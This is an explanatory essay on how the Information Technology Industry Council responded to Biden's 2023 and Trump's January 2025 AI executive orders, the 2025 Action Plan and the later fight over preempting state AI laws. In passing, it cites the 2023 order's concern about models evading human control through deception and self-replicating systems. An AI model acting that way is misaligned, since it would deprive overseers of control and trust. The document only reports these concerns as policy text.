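# The Information Technology Industry Council's response to Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI

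## ITI's qualified support for Biden's AI order in 2023

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a Washington-based trade association of technology companies. It welcomed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (the January 2025 order), which President Trump signed on January 23, 2025. About fifteen months earlier, ITI had given qualified support to a very different order, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI (the 2023 order), which Trump revoked on returning to office. Whether ITI changed its position depends on what it supported and objected to in 2023.

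Jason Oxman is ITI's president and chief executive. In *Written Statement of Jason Oxman* (2023), he says that its members include hardware, software, semiconductor, network equipment, cybersecurity and internet companies, and that AI is a priority for nearly all of them. (ITI is not ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which is a think tank.) Trade associations comment on executive orders because agencies then spend months writing the guidance, contract terms and rules that members will have to follow. Agency staff can learn from an early comment where the industry will help and where it will resist, and no single company has to put its own name to a complaint.

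An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. A president can use one to assign work to agencies, set deadlines and decide how the government buys and uses AI, but not to make new law or spend money that Congress has not appropriated. The next president can revoke it with a signature. Any duty it places on a private company must rest on an existing statute. When Biden signed the 2023 order, Tom Quaadman of the US Chamber of Commerce warned agencies to stay "within the limits of their Congressional mandates", as Fox Business reported in *Big tech, trade groups react to Biden's AI executive order*.

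### What the order required

Most of the 2023 order gave work to agencies, but Section 4.2 applied directly to companies. In that section of *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. He told the Secretary of Commerce to begin, within 90 days, requiring companies to submit reports.

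Companies developing or showing an intent to develop "dual-use foundation models" had to report their training plans, who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they protected the training process and the weights. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

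Biden's order defines a dual-use foundation model partly by its size but mostly by its abilities. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across a wide range of contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

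Nobody can tell from that definition whether a model will qualify before building and testing it. The order therefore came with interim compute thresholds, amounts of computation above which the reporting duty applied until Commerce wrote technical conditions of its own:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (an operation is roughly one addition or multiplication);
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations;
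- any cluster in a single data center with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to train a general model at the threshold. Real clusters run below their maximum, so training would take longer.

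The other provisions that ITI addressed put duties on the government alone. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards, had 270 days to produce guidance on safe AI development. This included guidelines for red-teaming and a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems. The National Science Foundation had 90 days to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a program giving researchers access to computing power and data. Agencies with authority over critical infrastructure had 90 days to assess how AI might make it more vulnerable, and had to repeat the assessment every year. The Treasury had 150 days to report on how financial institutions should manage AI-specific cybersecurity risks.

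### What ITI backed

Trade groups split over the order. FedScoop's *Tech groups push back on Biden AI executive order* (2023) covered the critics. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, attacked it as red tape. The Software & Information Industry Association offered "top-level support" but objected that the requirements on companies did not match the risks. TechNet praised the order. Axios noted in *Biden signs AI executive order sparking agency work* (2023) that some NetChoice members also belonged to groups that had welcomed it. The next day, the White House (2023) published a long list of admiring quotations that included neither ITI nor Oxman. Little can be inferred from the omission, since the list includes Quaadman, whose statement was half complaint.

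Oxman's written statement to a Senate forum, dated two days after Biden signed the order, does not mention it. ITI's fullest account of its view is the *Written Testimony of Courtney Lang* (2023). Lang, then ITI's vice president of policy for trust, data and technology, submitted it to a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee for a hearing on November 14, 2023. Lang was "supportive" of Biden's attempt to balance innovation with accountability, but added that recent debate had put too much weight on accountability. Lang then listed provisions that mattered to ITI's members and welcomed most of them.

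Lang's plainest endorsement was of NAIRR. He backed both the pilot and the CREATE AI Act, a bipartisan bill to establish the program in law. The case for NAIRR is that most universities and small companies cannot afford the computing power to train and test large models, and that research on how to measure AI risk suffers as a result. The program was easy for ITI to support because it regulates nobody and needs the kind of hardware and services that some ITI members sell. But a pilot under an executive order lasts only as long as presidents and appropriators want it to, so ITI had good reason to want the bill as well.

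Lang also pointed to a cybersecurity pilot. Biden had given the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security 180 days each to try out AI tools, such as large language models, for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in critical government software. Lang thought the pilot showed what AI could do for defenders. On foreign policy, Lang said little beyond calling it "helpful" that the order recognized the American role in promoting responsible AI abroad.

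ITI also welcomed NIST's new tasks. Its members had helped to develop the Risk Management Framework and were adopting it, and Lang called the planned guidance on evaluation, auditing and red-teaming critical to managing risk in practice. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued for this work in a post on X, quoted by The Washington Times (2023), saying that "you can't manage what you can't measure". But Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also quoted in the article, feared that the administration would turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime".

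Thierer had some grounds for this. In section 4.3, Biden told officials to build the NIST framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and then to take steps to make all or part of those guidelines mandatory. Lang did not address that clause. In the testimony, Lang did oppose treating all AI in critical infrastructure as high-risk, arguing that many uses there are harmless and that the label should cover only components that perform safety functions. But Lang also thought it reasonable to expect a baseline of risk-reducing practices in high-risk settings, and ITI had encouraged the government to explore writing the framework into federal contracts. ITI was therefore open to giving the framework some force, depending on how the AI was used.

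Regulation by sector was the part of the order closest to ITI's existing views. Lang argued that agencies know their own fields and can best judge how AI changes them, and that existing law often already covers the harm. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act, for instance, lets the Federal Communications Commission deal with robocalls whether or not AI wrote the script. Quaadman worried that short, overlapping deadlines would leave too little time for consultation and produce badly informed rules.

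A sector approach also leaves a gap before deployment, as Lang's own testimony helps to show. Lang distinguished the developer of a foundation model from the deployer, the company that puts it to a particular use. The developer often cannot know what that use will be, but is best placed to manage risks in the model itself. Bank and health regulators see how banks and hospitals use a model, but they have no obvious reason to examine it before anyone deploys it, which is when section 4.2 applied.

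### The duty to report

Lang raised two objections, both to section 4.2. The first was that companies would have to give the government reports that might contain sensitive or proprietary information, but the order left open who within the Commerce Department would collect this information, for what purpose, and how the department would protect it.

Lang was right on the first and third points. Biden had named only the Secretary of Commerce and had set out no safeguards for the data in that section. The complaint about purpose was a little unfair, because the section does give the purpose of ensuring and verifying the continuous availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure. But that is broad enough to justify almost any use of the information, so it was reasonable to ask for a narrower purpose.

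ITI had "questions" about Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, but Lang did not call the duty unlawful or ask Biden to withdraw it. This left ITI free to work with Commerce on the details. Others came much closer to calling the duty unlawful. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, argued that Biden had stretched the act beyond its text and history, since Congress wrote it to boost production and stockpile goods, not to extract disclosures. Neil Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, made a similar charge of overreach at a House hearing the following March.

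Ten months after Lang testified, Commerce supplied most of the missing answers in a proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also handles export controls, would collect the information. BIS wanted to know how many American companies could build advanced AI models, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defense suppliers to use. It also wanted warning of dangerous capabilities that an adversary might exploit. It based its legal authority on language in the Defense Production Act that lets the president require reports and study the state of industry. That language counts against the argument that Mercatus made after the 2024 election. The data would be covered by the act's confidentiality provision, which forbids disclosure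 unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defense.

This answer was decent but incomplete. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" but was still asking the public how to collect and store it. It also reserved the right to ask about topics beyond those it listed. It had already sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, more than seven months before publishing the proposal, which gives some support to Lang's complaint that the requirement came before the explanation.

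The reporting burden looks light. Companies would notify BIS each quarter of any covered activity planned for the next six months and answer its questions within 30 days. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies would exceed the thresholds and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, which is little work for a firm that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

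The comments other trade groups filed in October 2024 were correspondingly modest. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), asked for annual instead of quarterly reports. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) supported the rule's aim and asked for reports once or twice a year, with safeguards.

### Computing power as a sign of risk

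Lang also objected that Biden had implied some models were riskier than others by attaching duties to those above a certain amount of computation. It was not clear to ITI that "compute power is necessarily an indicator of risk". Lang urged Commerce to specify which risks the obligations were meant to address.

This applied a principle ITI had been presenting to Congress for months. Seven weeks before the order, ITI's *Written Testimony of Rob Strayer* (2023) told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers should identify risks in the context of a specific use of AI. Oxman repeated the principle on November 1, asking Congress to regulate high-impact uses and "not entire classes of AI technology systems". A compute threshold singles out a class of technology regardless of how it is used.

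The order itself provides good evidence for Lang's doubt. Its threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower than the general one, which makes sense only if the same amount of computation can be far more dangerous in one field than in another. Falling costs are also a problem for any fixed threshold. Strayer cited an estimate that the cost of computing for AI training falls by 70 percent a year. At that rate, a training run costs 9 percent of its original price after two years and under 3 percent after three, so a threshold that at first covers a few very large companies will later cover many more. BIS expected the number of covered companies to grow and planned to update the thresholds as that happened.

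The case for counting operations is mainly practical. A developer can estimate the computation for a training run before it starts, but has to wait to test what the model can do. Section 4.2 covered planned training, so it needed a measure available at the planning stage. The threshold was also high enough that, according to BIS, it exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" when the proposed rule came out. A developer that crossed it had to file a report but faced no ban or licensing requirement, so catching a harmless model led only to some paperwork. Lang's objection is stronger for the opposite error, a dangerous model trained with less computation, which Commerce would not have learned about under this test.

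BIS did not move closer to ITI's position on this point. Its list of concerns (biological weapons, software exploits, influence operations, self-replicating systems) came almost word for word from the order. The proposed rule kept the 10^26 figure and made any training run above it reportable, with no test of the model's abilities at that step. BIS did raise the networking threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines sit in one data center. It left the biological models to a separate survey. Hodan Omaar (2024) also questioned computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, which is part of ITIF.

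The comment period closed on October 11, 2024, a little over three months before Trump took office and revoked the order. BIS apparently never issued a final rule.

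## The January 2025 order and ITI's welcome

Trump dealt with Biden's AI policy in two orders, which he signed three days apart. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, he signed Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", which revoked many of Biden's orders on a range of subjects, including his 2023 order on AI. A note to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* cites section 2(ggg) of Trump's order as the provision that revoked it.

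On January 23, 2025, after the repeal, Trump issued an order that set a new AI policy and told officials how to undo what agencies had done under the old one. This order is easy to mistake for the repeal because its opening section contains the words "This order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but no later clause revokes anything by name.

The reporting duty and the compute thresholds, the two things ITI had objected to in 2023, both ended on January 20, three days before the January 2025 order. The order ITI welcomed therefore could not have relieved its members of either.

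Trump did not revoke all of Biden's orders on AI. Executive Order 14141, which Biden signed on January 14, 2025, to get AI infrastructure built, stayed in force until July 23, according to the same note. Trump also gave two of his policy directors 45 days to list further Biden actions to rescind, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *Trump Administration Early Executive Orders Signal Shift in AI Policy*.

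### How the January 2025 order works

The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes up two pages in its official text, while Biden's 2023 order filled 36 pages of the Federal Register. Biden's order opened by describing AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". Trump's order discusses leadership and barriers to it, and does not contain the word "risk".

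Section 2 of the order makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Officials have to judge both old and new policies against this goal.

Trump then called for an Action Plan within 180 days, by July 22, 2025. He assigned it to his assistant for science and technology, his national security adviser, and his special advisor for AI and crypto, the Silicon Valley venture capitalist David Sacks. Sacks was also to co-chair the president's council of science advisers, as the law firm Davis Polk noted in *Trump administration signals support for domestic AI development*. The economic and domestic policy assistants and the budget director also had to help draft the plan. Commerce and NIST, which had done much of the work under the 2023 order, would join only if the science and national security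 assistants thought them relevant.

The order did not require these officials to consult companies or the public, or even to publish the plan, but a notice in the Federal Register (2025) on February 6 invited anyone interested, including industry groups, to comment by March 15 on what the plan should contain. This was probably the order's most useful result for a trade association, which could now try to shape the policy before it was written.

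The review of Biden-era work was the part with immediate effect. Axios' *Trump signs AI and tech executive orders* (2025) described it as an instruction to review and freeze any policies stemming from the 2023 order. The text is more limited than that. It works in three steps:

- The same three officials look at everything agencies did under the 2023 order, including regulations, directives and "other actions".
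- They pick out whatever is, or may be, inconsistent with the dominance policy or an obstacle to it.
- The head of the agency concerned suspends, revises or rescinds the action, or proposes to, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".

The legal qualification matters because an agency usually cannot drop a final regulation immediately. It has to propose the change and take comments, as it did when it made the rule. Trump allowed for the delay by telling agencies to grant every available exemption in the meantime. A voluntary guideline is much easier to drop, since the agency can simply withdraw it.

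The test is very loose, since an action only has to be one that "may be" inconsistent. Officials could disagree, for example, over whether a NIST guideline on red-teaming is an obstacle because it slows down a release, or serves dominance because it helps American companies sell models that foreign customers trust. The order does not settle the matter. Trump also set no date for finishing the review and did not ask for a public list of results.

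Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days, until March 24, to revise two memoranda as needed to fit the new policy. Memorandum M-24-10 covered how agencies use AI and included minimum safeguards for uses that affect people's rights or safety. M-24-18 covered how agencies buy AI. Because Trump asked for revisions, both memoranda stayed in force until OMB replaced them.

### What the repeal undid

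By January 2025, agencies had finished much of the work the 2023 order required, and revoking the order did not undo it. The deadlines for the tasks ITI had singled out ran from 90 to 270 days, and Trump revoked the order 448 days after Biden signed it. The National Science Foundation had opened the NAIRR pilot in January 2024, and NIST had published the generative AI companion to its framework that July.

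The revocation of Biden's order left the status of agencies' work under it uncertain, as the law firm Wiley noted on January 22 in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). Two days later, in *Trump Administration Issues New AI Executive Order* (2025), Wiley wrote that the revocation had left "big questions" about the many completed and ongoing agency actions. Trump ordered a review to help resolve these questions. Davis Polk warned that the review might jeopardize recommendations in agency reports on cybersecurity, bioengineering, education and civil rights.

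The repeal did more damage to the 2023 order's ongoing requirements. The order no longer directed agencies to repeat their assessments of AI in critical infrastructure each year. Davis Polk noted that developers also no longer had to report the results of their safety tests.

Critics argued that Trump had exposed the public to harm by repealing Biden's order without a replacement. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, defended Biden's order in MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden Era AI Executive Order*. She said that agencies had put significant time into guidance that helped various sectors adopt AI while respecting "people's rights and safety", and that this work was largely in line with Trump's own first-term priorities. Trump's record gives that last point some support. In December 2020 he signed an order on trustworthy AI in the federal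 government, which told agencies to follow a set of principles and keep inventories of their AI uses.

In most areas, the public lost less protection than the criticism suggests. The 2023 order had not banned or licensed any model. Laws on discrimination, consumer fraud and product liability still applied to AI after the order was revoked on January 20, and the safeguards on agencies' own use of AI stayed in place while OMB revised them.

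The critics have a stronger case on the reporting duty. Ending it deprived the government of an early warning of dangerous capabilities, and Congress had passed no law requiring the same information. The promised replacement was a plan due in six months, which could not by itself require a company to report anything. This left a real gap, even though few companies would have had to report.

### The industry's applause

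Searches did not turn up the text of ITI's January statement, so the closest evidence of its attitude is the comments it sent the administration in March. MeriTalk's *Tech Leaders Tell Trump to Keep AI Regulations Light* reports that ITI and another industry group, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, praised the administration's commitment to a largely deregulated approach.

The praise is a reporter's paraphrase and covers two organizations at once. ITI also had reason to avoid criticism, because it was writing to the people who would draft the Action Plan. The words that MeriTalk quotes directly from ITI are less enthusiastic than the paraphrase. Alongside its praise for deregulation, ITI asked for a "holistic framework" that would support innovation and investment, and for Congress to pass a law so that state laws would not accumulate.

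A similar trade group, the Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025), which represents makers of business software, did issue a short statement that day. It came from Aaron Cooper, its head of global policy, who began with "We applaud". In his view, the most important thing about the order was that it made improving lives, the economy and security the overarching objective of AI policy. This paraphrases section 2 fairly, but omits the word "dominance".

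Cooper offered BSA's help with the Action Plan. Cooper said companies faced "a myriad of regulations and proposals" from different agencies and all 50 states, and that the country would do better with clear and consistent national rules. Cooper did not address the repeal, the reporting duty, or Trump's demand for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". That demand could easily become a burden on software companies if the government made it a condition of sale.

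BSA had also given the 2023 order qualified approval. Testifying for BSA before a House committee that December, Goodloe (2023) called some of the order's provisions "notable and important obligations" whose effects would depend on how agencies carried them out, and gave the new reporting requirements as the first example. BSA later applauded the next president's order without attacking the 2023 one.

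NetChoice had opposed the 2023 order from the start. Its chief executive, Steve DelBianco, celebrated the repeal and said Trump was getting rid of Biden's "restrictive rules on energy production and AI development", Quartz reported. BSA instead welcomed the new administration's direction and discussed the rules it wanted next, and ITI did the same, as far as its March comments show.

### Provision by provision

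ITI's 2023 testimony makes it possible to check how the two orders treated each thing it cared about.

| What ITI addressed | ITI's view in November 2023 | Situation on January 23, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from AI developers and owners of large clusters | Had questions | Gone since January 20 |
| Compute thresholds | Doubted that they measure risk | Gone since January 20 |
| NAIRR pilot | Supported it | Subject to review |
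| Pilot of AI tools for cyber defense | Welcomed it | Deadline long past, any results subject to review |
| NIST guidance on generative AI and red-teaming | Called it critical | Subject to review |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Members were adopting it | Outside the review |
| NIST's framework in OMB guidance | Had encouraged it | OMB had to revise its memoranda |
| Sector-by-sector work by agencies | Preferred this approach | Subject to review |
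| American leadership abroad | Found its inclusion helpful | Leadership kept, cooperation not mentioned |

ITI got more than it had asked for on the two provisions it had questioned. The repeal made Lang's questions about companies' information irrelevant, along with the Commerce Department's answers. But it did not settle ITI's objection to compute thresholds, because Trump removed the reporting duty without proposing a better measure of risk. The Defense Production Act is still law, and section 6 of the January 2025 order preserves agencies' statutory powers, so a later president could bring back the duty and reopen the dispute over thresholds.

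The provisions ITI had supported fared worse, at least on paper. NAIRR was probably the most exposed, because Congress had not passed the CREATE AI Act before its session ended on January 3, 2025, and the pilot had no law of its own. Trump named none of the programs, though, and being subject to review did not mean that he opposed them. It is hard to see how giving researchers computing power would obstruct American dominance. NIST's guidance was a likelier target, since officials who disliked Biden's approach could treat even voluntary safety advice as a barrier.

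The review did not cover the framework ITI valued most, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, because NIST had published it in January 2023, nine months before Biden signed his order. The framework's role in government buying, which ITI had hoped to expand, was less secure because Trump had told OMB to revise its guidance on using and buying AI.

### Did ITI change its mind?

The case that it did rests on what the new policy left out. Lang had told Congress that "both are needed", meaning innovation and accountability, and had called public trust the overarching goal of any AI framework. The January 2025 order makes neither accountability nor public trust a goal. Lang had discussed bias in terms of discrimination and the technical standards needed to assess it, while Trump was worried about ideological bias. If ITI was as pleased with Trump's approach as MeriTalk's paraphrase suggests, it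 was pleased with a policy that had dropped the balance between innovation and accountability it used to praise.

But ITI's 2023 testimony already contained most of the views it would need to sincerely welcome Trump's order on removing barriers. Lang complained that accountability was getting too much of the attention, and tied national security to "continued U.S. technological leadership in AI". In the same month, Oxman wanted government's role "limited to addressing critical risks in specific use cases". ITI wanted Congress to pass new laws only where existing ones fell short.

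The documents better fit the second reading, that ITI kept its priorities and changed its emphasis. If ITI had changed its views, it would have turned against something it had backed, such as the NIST framework or NAIRR, or claimed that the reporting duty had always been unlawful. Nothing in MeriTalk's account of the March comments suggests it did either. Praise for a new president is weak evidence either way, because trade associations need access to whoever is in office, and BSA was polite about both orders.

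ITI's choice of emphasis still mattered because Trump's officials were deciding which of Biden's programs to keep. If ITI had talked only about deregulation, it would have given them no reason to keep the programs its members used. Its detailed requests are therefore better evidence of its priorities than its praise.

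## What ITI asked for next, and what it got

In its March 2025 comments on the Action Plan, ITI asked for a federal AI law that would override state laws (preemption), simpler government purchasing, more use of AI in cyber defense, support for worker training, and better access to federal data. Few people in Washington object to worker training or simpler purchasing, but preemption is far more contentious because it would take power from state legislatures. ITI was still campaigning for it months after the plan came out.

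### The March 2025 requests

ITI warned that without a federal law, a "tidal wave of state legislative activity" could defeat the administration's own goals of avoiding overregulation and keeping America ahead in technology, MeriTalk reported. Trump cannot revoke a Colorado law as he revoked Biden's order. Software companies usually sell one product nationwide, and making a separate version for each state costs money, so a company that faces one strict state law may follow it everywhere. That state's legislature then in effect sets the national rule. Removing federal rules also gives states more reason to write their own.

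This is a good account of how state laws could frustrate a deregulating president, but it was a forecast, and it somewhat exaggerated the situation in March 2025. MeriTalk described the state laws it mentioned, in Colorado and Utah, as "narrowly tailored". ITI also didn't specify how much the federal law should require, and a law that overrides state rules can be strict or require almost nothing.

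ITI wanted the government to use AI to detect cyberattacks, and to protect AI systems through cryptography and secure training methods. On the workforce, it wanted education and retraining programs, incentives for companies to develop talent, and closer collaboration between companies and universities. ITI and the Alliance for Digital Innovation both asked for faster purchasing. They also wanted agencies to digitize government records and put their data into standard formats, with privacy protections.

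### What the Action Plan contained

The White House published the Action Plan on July 23, 2025, with sections on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It is an advisory document "without force of law", according to *AI in every home*, an analysis by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. "Adopted" in the table below therefore means only that the White House recommended something close to what ITI wanted. The last three rows cover work that ITI had backed in 2023.

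| What ITI wanted | What the plan recommended | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A federal law preempting state AI laws | Limits on AI funding for states with burdensome rules, and a review by the Federal Communications Commission | Absent |
| Simpler government purchasing | A shared purchasing system from which agencies could choose among models | Adopted |
| AI for cyber defense, and protection of AI systems | A center for sharing information on AI threats, and guidance on securing AI systems | Adopted |
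| Workforce training | AI education, retraining, and tax-free employer support for training | Adopted |
| Access to federal data | Quality standards for scientific data and secure access to restricted data | Partly adopted |
| NAIRR | More private partners for the pilot and a permanent operating capability | Adopted, but without a call for a law |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Removal of references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change | Partly adopted |
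| NIST's work on testing AI | Guidelines for agencies' own evaluations, and investment in the science of measurement | Adopted |

ITI did well on this count, but no source shows that its comments caused any of these provisions. The government received 10,068 responses that addressed its request, according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the official page for the consultation. IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* noted that several other companies and industry groups also wanted Congress to act before states produced a patchwork of laws. Requests on purchasing and training were popular, and officials might well have granted them without hearing from ITI.

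The table lists preemption as "absent" because the plan offered something much weaker. Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, a law firm's summary, describes two measures against state rules. Agencies would steer AI funding away from states with overly restrictive laws, and the Federal Communications Commission would check whether state laws interfered with its authority. A state willing to lose the money could keep its law. The White House also wrote that Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws", a position well short of a single national standard. American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* argued that even the plan's useful steps would be unenforceable until Congress acted.

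The plan and the executive orders that accompanied it promised faster government purchasing of AI tools, but also prohibited agencies from buying "so-called 'woke' AI tools", according to the law firm Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025). This made Trump's January demand for AI free of ideological bias a condition of selling AI to the government. Officials also planned to revise the federal playbooks for responding to cybersecurity incidents to cover AI systems, as IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* reported.

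NAIRR and NIST's work fared better in the review of Biden-era programs than ITI might have feared in January. NAIRR kept its pilot, and the White House wanted a "lean and sustainable" organization to run it. That fits the long-term federal research investment ITI recommended in a May filing, which ExecutiveGov's *ITI Responds to White House AI R&D Strategic Plan RFI* describes. But the White House did not ask Congress to pass the law ITI had supported in 2023.

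NIST's framework kept its basic method, in which an organization sets up oversight of its AI systems and identifies, measures and manages their risks. The deletions would matter most to companies that used the framework to deal with discrimination. NIST's testing work gained support, and the *2025 AI Action Plan* entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists evaluations and national security assessments among the plan's priorities. Trump's officials had dropped much of Biden's language about safety but kept much of the technical work.

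Oxman welcomed the plan and praised its measures on energy and infrastructure, exports of American AI, and adoption of the technology. He also asked the government, as a technology customer, to modernize its own aging systems. Anthropic's approval came with a reservation about risk. In a White House collection of reactions archived by the American Presidency Project, the company looked forward to helping with the plan while "ensuring appropriate attention to catastrophic risks".

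ITI had asked for faster permits for energy and construction projects. On December 1, 2026, Congress sent Trump the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which overhauls federal permitting. Oxman called it "a major win for American innovation" in ITI's *Final Passage of BAAJA is a Major Win for American Economic Competitiveness* (Janae Washington, 2026).

### The campaign for preemption

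Congress rejected one attempt to limit state AI laws before the Action Plan appeared. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws into a budget bill, and the Senate version tied it to federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support for Commerce Committee's AI* lists ITI as a supporter. The Consumer Technology Association, also listed, explicitly asked for the moratorium. ITI's quoted statement opens with the need to invest in infrastructure, so its listing is weak evidence that it wanted a moratorium.

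The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 in July, after "weeks of intense debate" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Action Plan, published three weeks later, included funding limits that look like a milder version of the same idea. The Senate debate probably influenced those limits more than anyone's comments in March did.

According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, preemption replaces state law with federal law, while a moratorium only pauses the states' authority and doesn't require any federal standard in its place. ITI said it wanted a federal framework, which is easier to defend than a moratorium alone, at least if the framework has real content.

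The White House's science office then asked the public which federal rules were holding AI back, as the Action Plan had recommended. In its October 2025 reply, ITI again asked for a coordinated federal framework and changes to outdated policies, according to Kristen Smith's *ITI Calls for Unified Federal Framework to Streamline AI Regulation* (2025). Oxman was more explicit in MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'*, urging Trump and Congress to set a national standard that preempts state laws.

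Trump agreed, and that November he declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Andy Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On November 20, Republicans in Congress tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass. Four days later, Charlie Bullock (2025) pointed out in *AI Federalism* that they had not published the preemption text.

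With no law expected soon, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some broadband money to states whose AI laws are "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Neither measure overrides a state law, because the task force has to persuade a judge and a state can keep its law by giving up the money.

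In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. According to the National Law Review, its four-page framework would let states keep their general laws against fraud, their protections for children and consumers, their zoning powers, and control over their own use of AI. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* called the framework "thin on details". In July the Federal Trade Commission issued a proposed statement that federal rules impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's to the extent they conflict.

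Colorado gave industry more relief than any of these federal moves did. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing the state's 2024 AI Act with a version that relies mainly on notices to consumers. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the old law, but no court had ruled. The lawsuits may have influenced legislators, though businesses had already been pressuring the state for some time.

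### The case for state laws

Opponents of preemption argue that state laws are the only AI-specific protection many people have, because Congress has passed no general AI law. If the federal government blocks those laws without replacing them, someone harmed by an AI hiring or insurance system has only older statutes to rely on. States can also try different rules, and Congress can learn from the results before it writes a national law.

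Tech Policy Press' *Do We Need a NIST for the States?* argues that the moratorium's wording was vague enough to cover functions found in most digital products. Large AI companies could afford to litigate every unclear case, while a state attorney general might have a handful of lawyers. Some states would then drop even cases brought under decades-old consumer law, whether or not the moratorium covered them.

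Alan Butler, president of the privacy group EPIC, wrote that Trump "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", and EPIC told the Federal Trade Commission that it lacks that authority too. Butler is right about the president. The commission's claim to that authority is more arguable, because federal law can implicitly displace state law that conflicts with it, but no court has yet accepted the claim for state AI laws.

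These objections are very strong against a moratorium but weaker against ITI's request, because a strict federal law could protect people better than a few scattered state laws. But the White House wanted a "minimally burdensome" standard, and ITI had tied its argument to Trump's goal of avoiding overregulation. Anyone worried about losing state protections had good reason to want to see the federal rules first.

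### Where preemption stands

As of early December 2026, no federal statute generally preempts state AI laws. Outside the budget process, such a statute usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore support from both parties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June that would have blocked certain state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

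Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In return, states could not impose new substantive duties on developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws and their rules for companies that deploy AI.

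On November 19, Broadband Breakfast reported, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but leave stricter ones in force. This would undo much of the benefit ITI wants. A company that complied with the federal law could still have to meet a tougher rule in California or New York, and lawyers would have to work out which rule is tougher. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes another trade association's case for a single set of rules.

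The November midterm elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, made a federal floor, a minimum standard that states can exceed, more likely. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Lisa Klaassen, Kate Klonick and Athena Smith expect that the result could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws. That would give ITI the federal law it asked for but leave most of the patchwork it wanted the law to end.

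### Voluntary review before release

Trump had meanwhile returned to the issue that troubled ITI most in 2023, which was what developers of powerful models should share with the government. He was due to sign an order on the subject on May 21, 2026, but rejected the draft hours before, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR described the version he signed on June 2 as "scaled-back" in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

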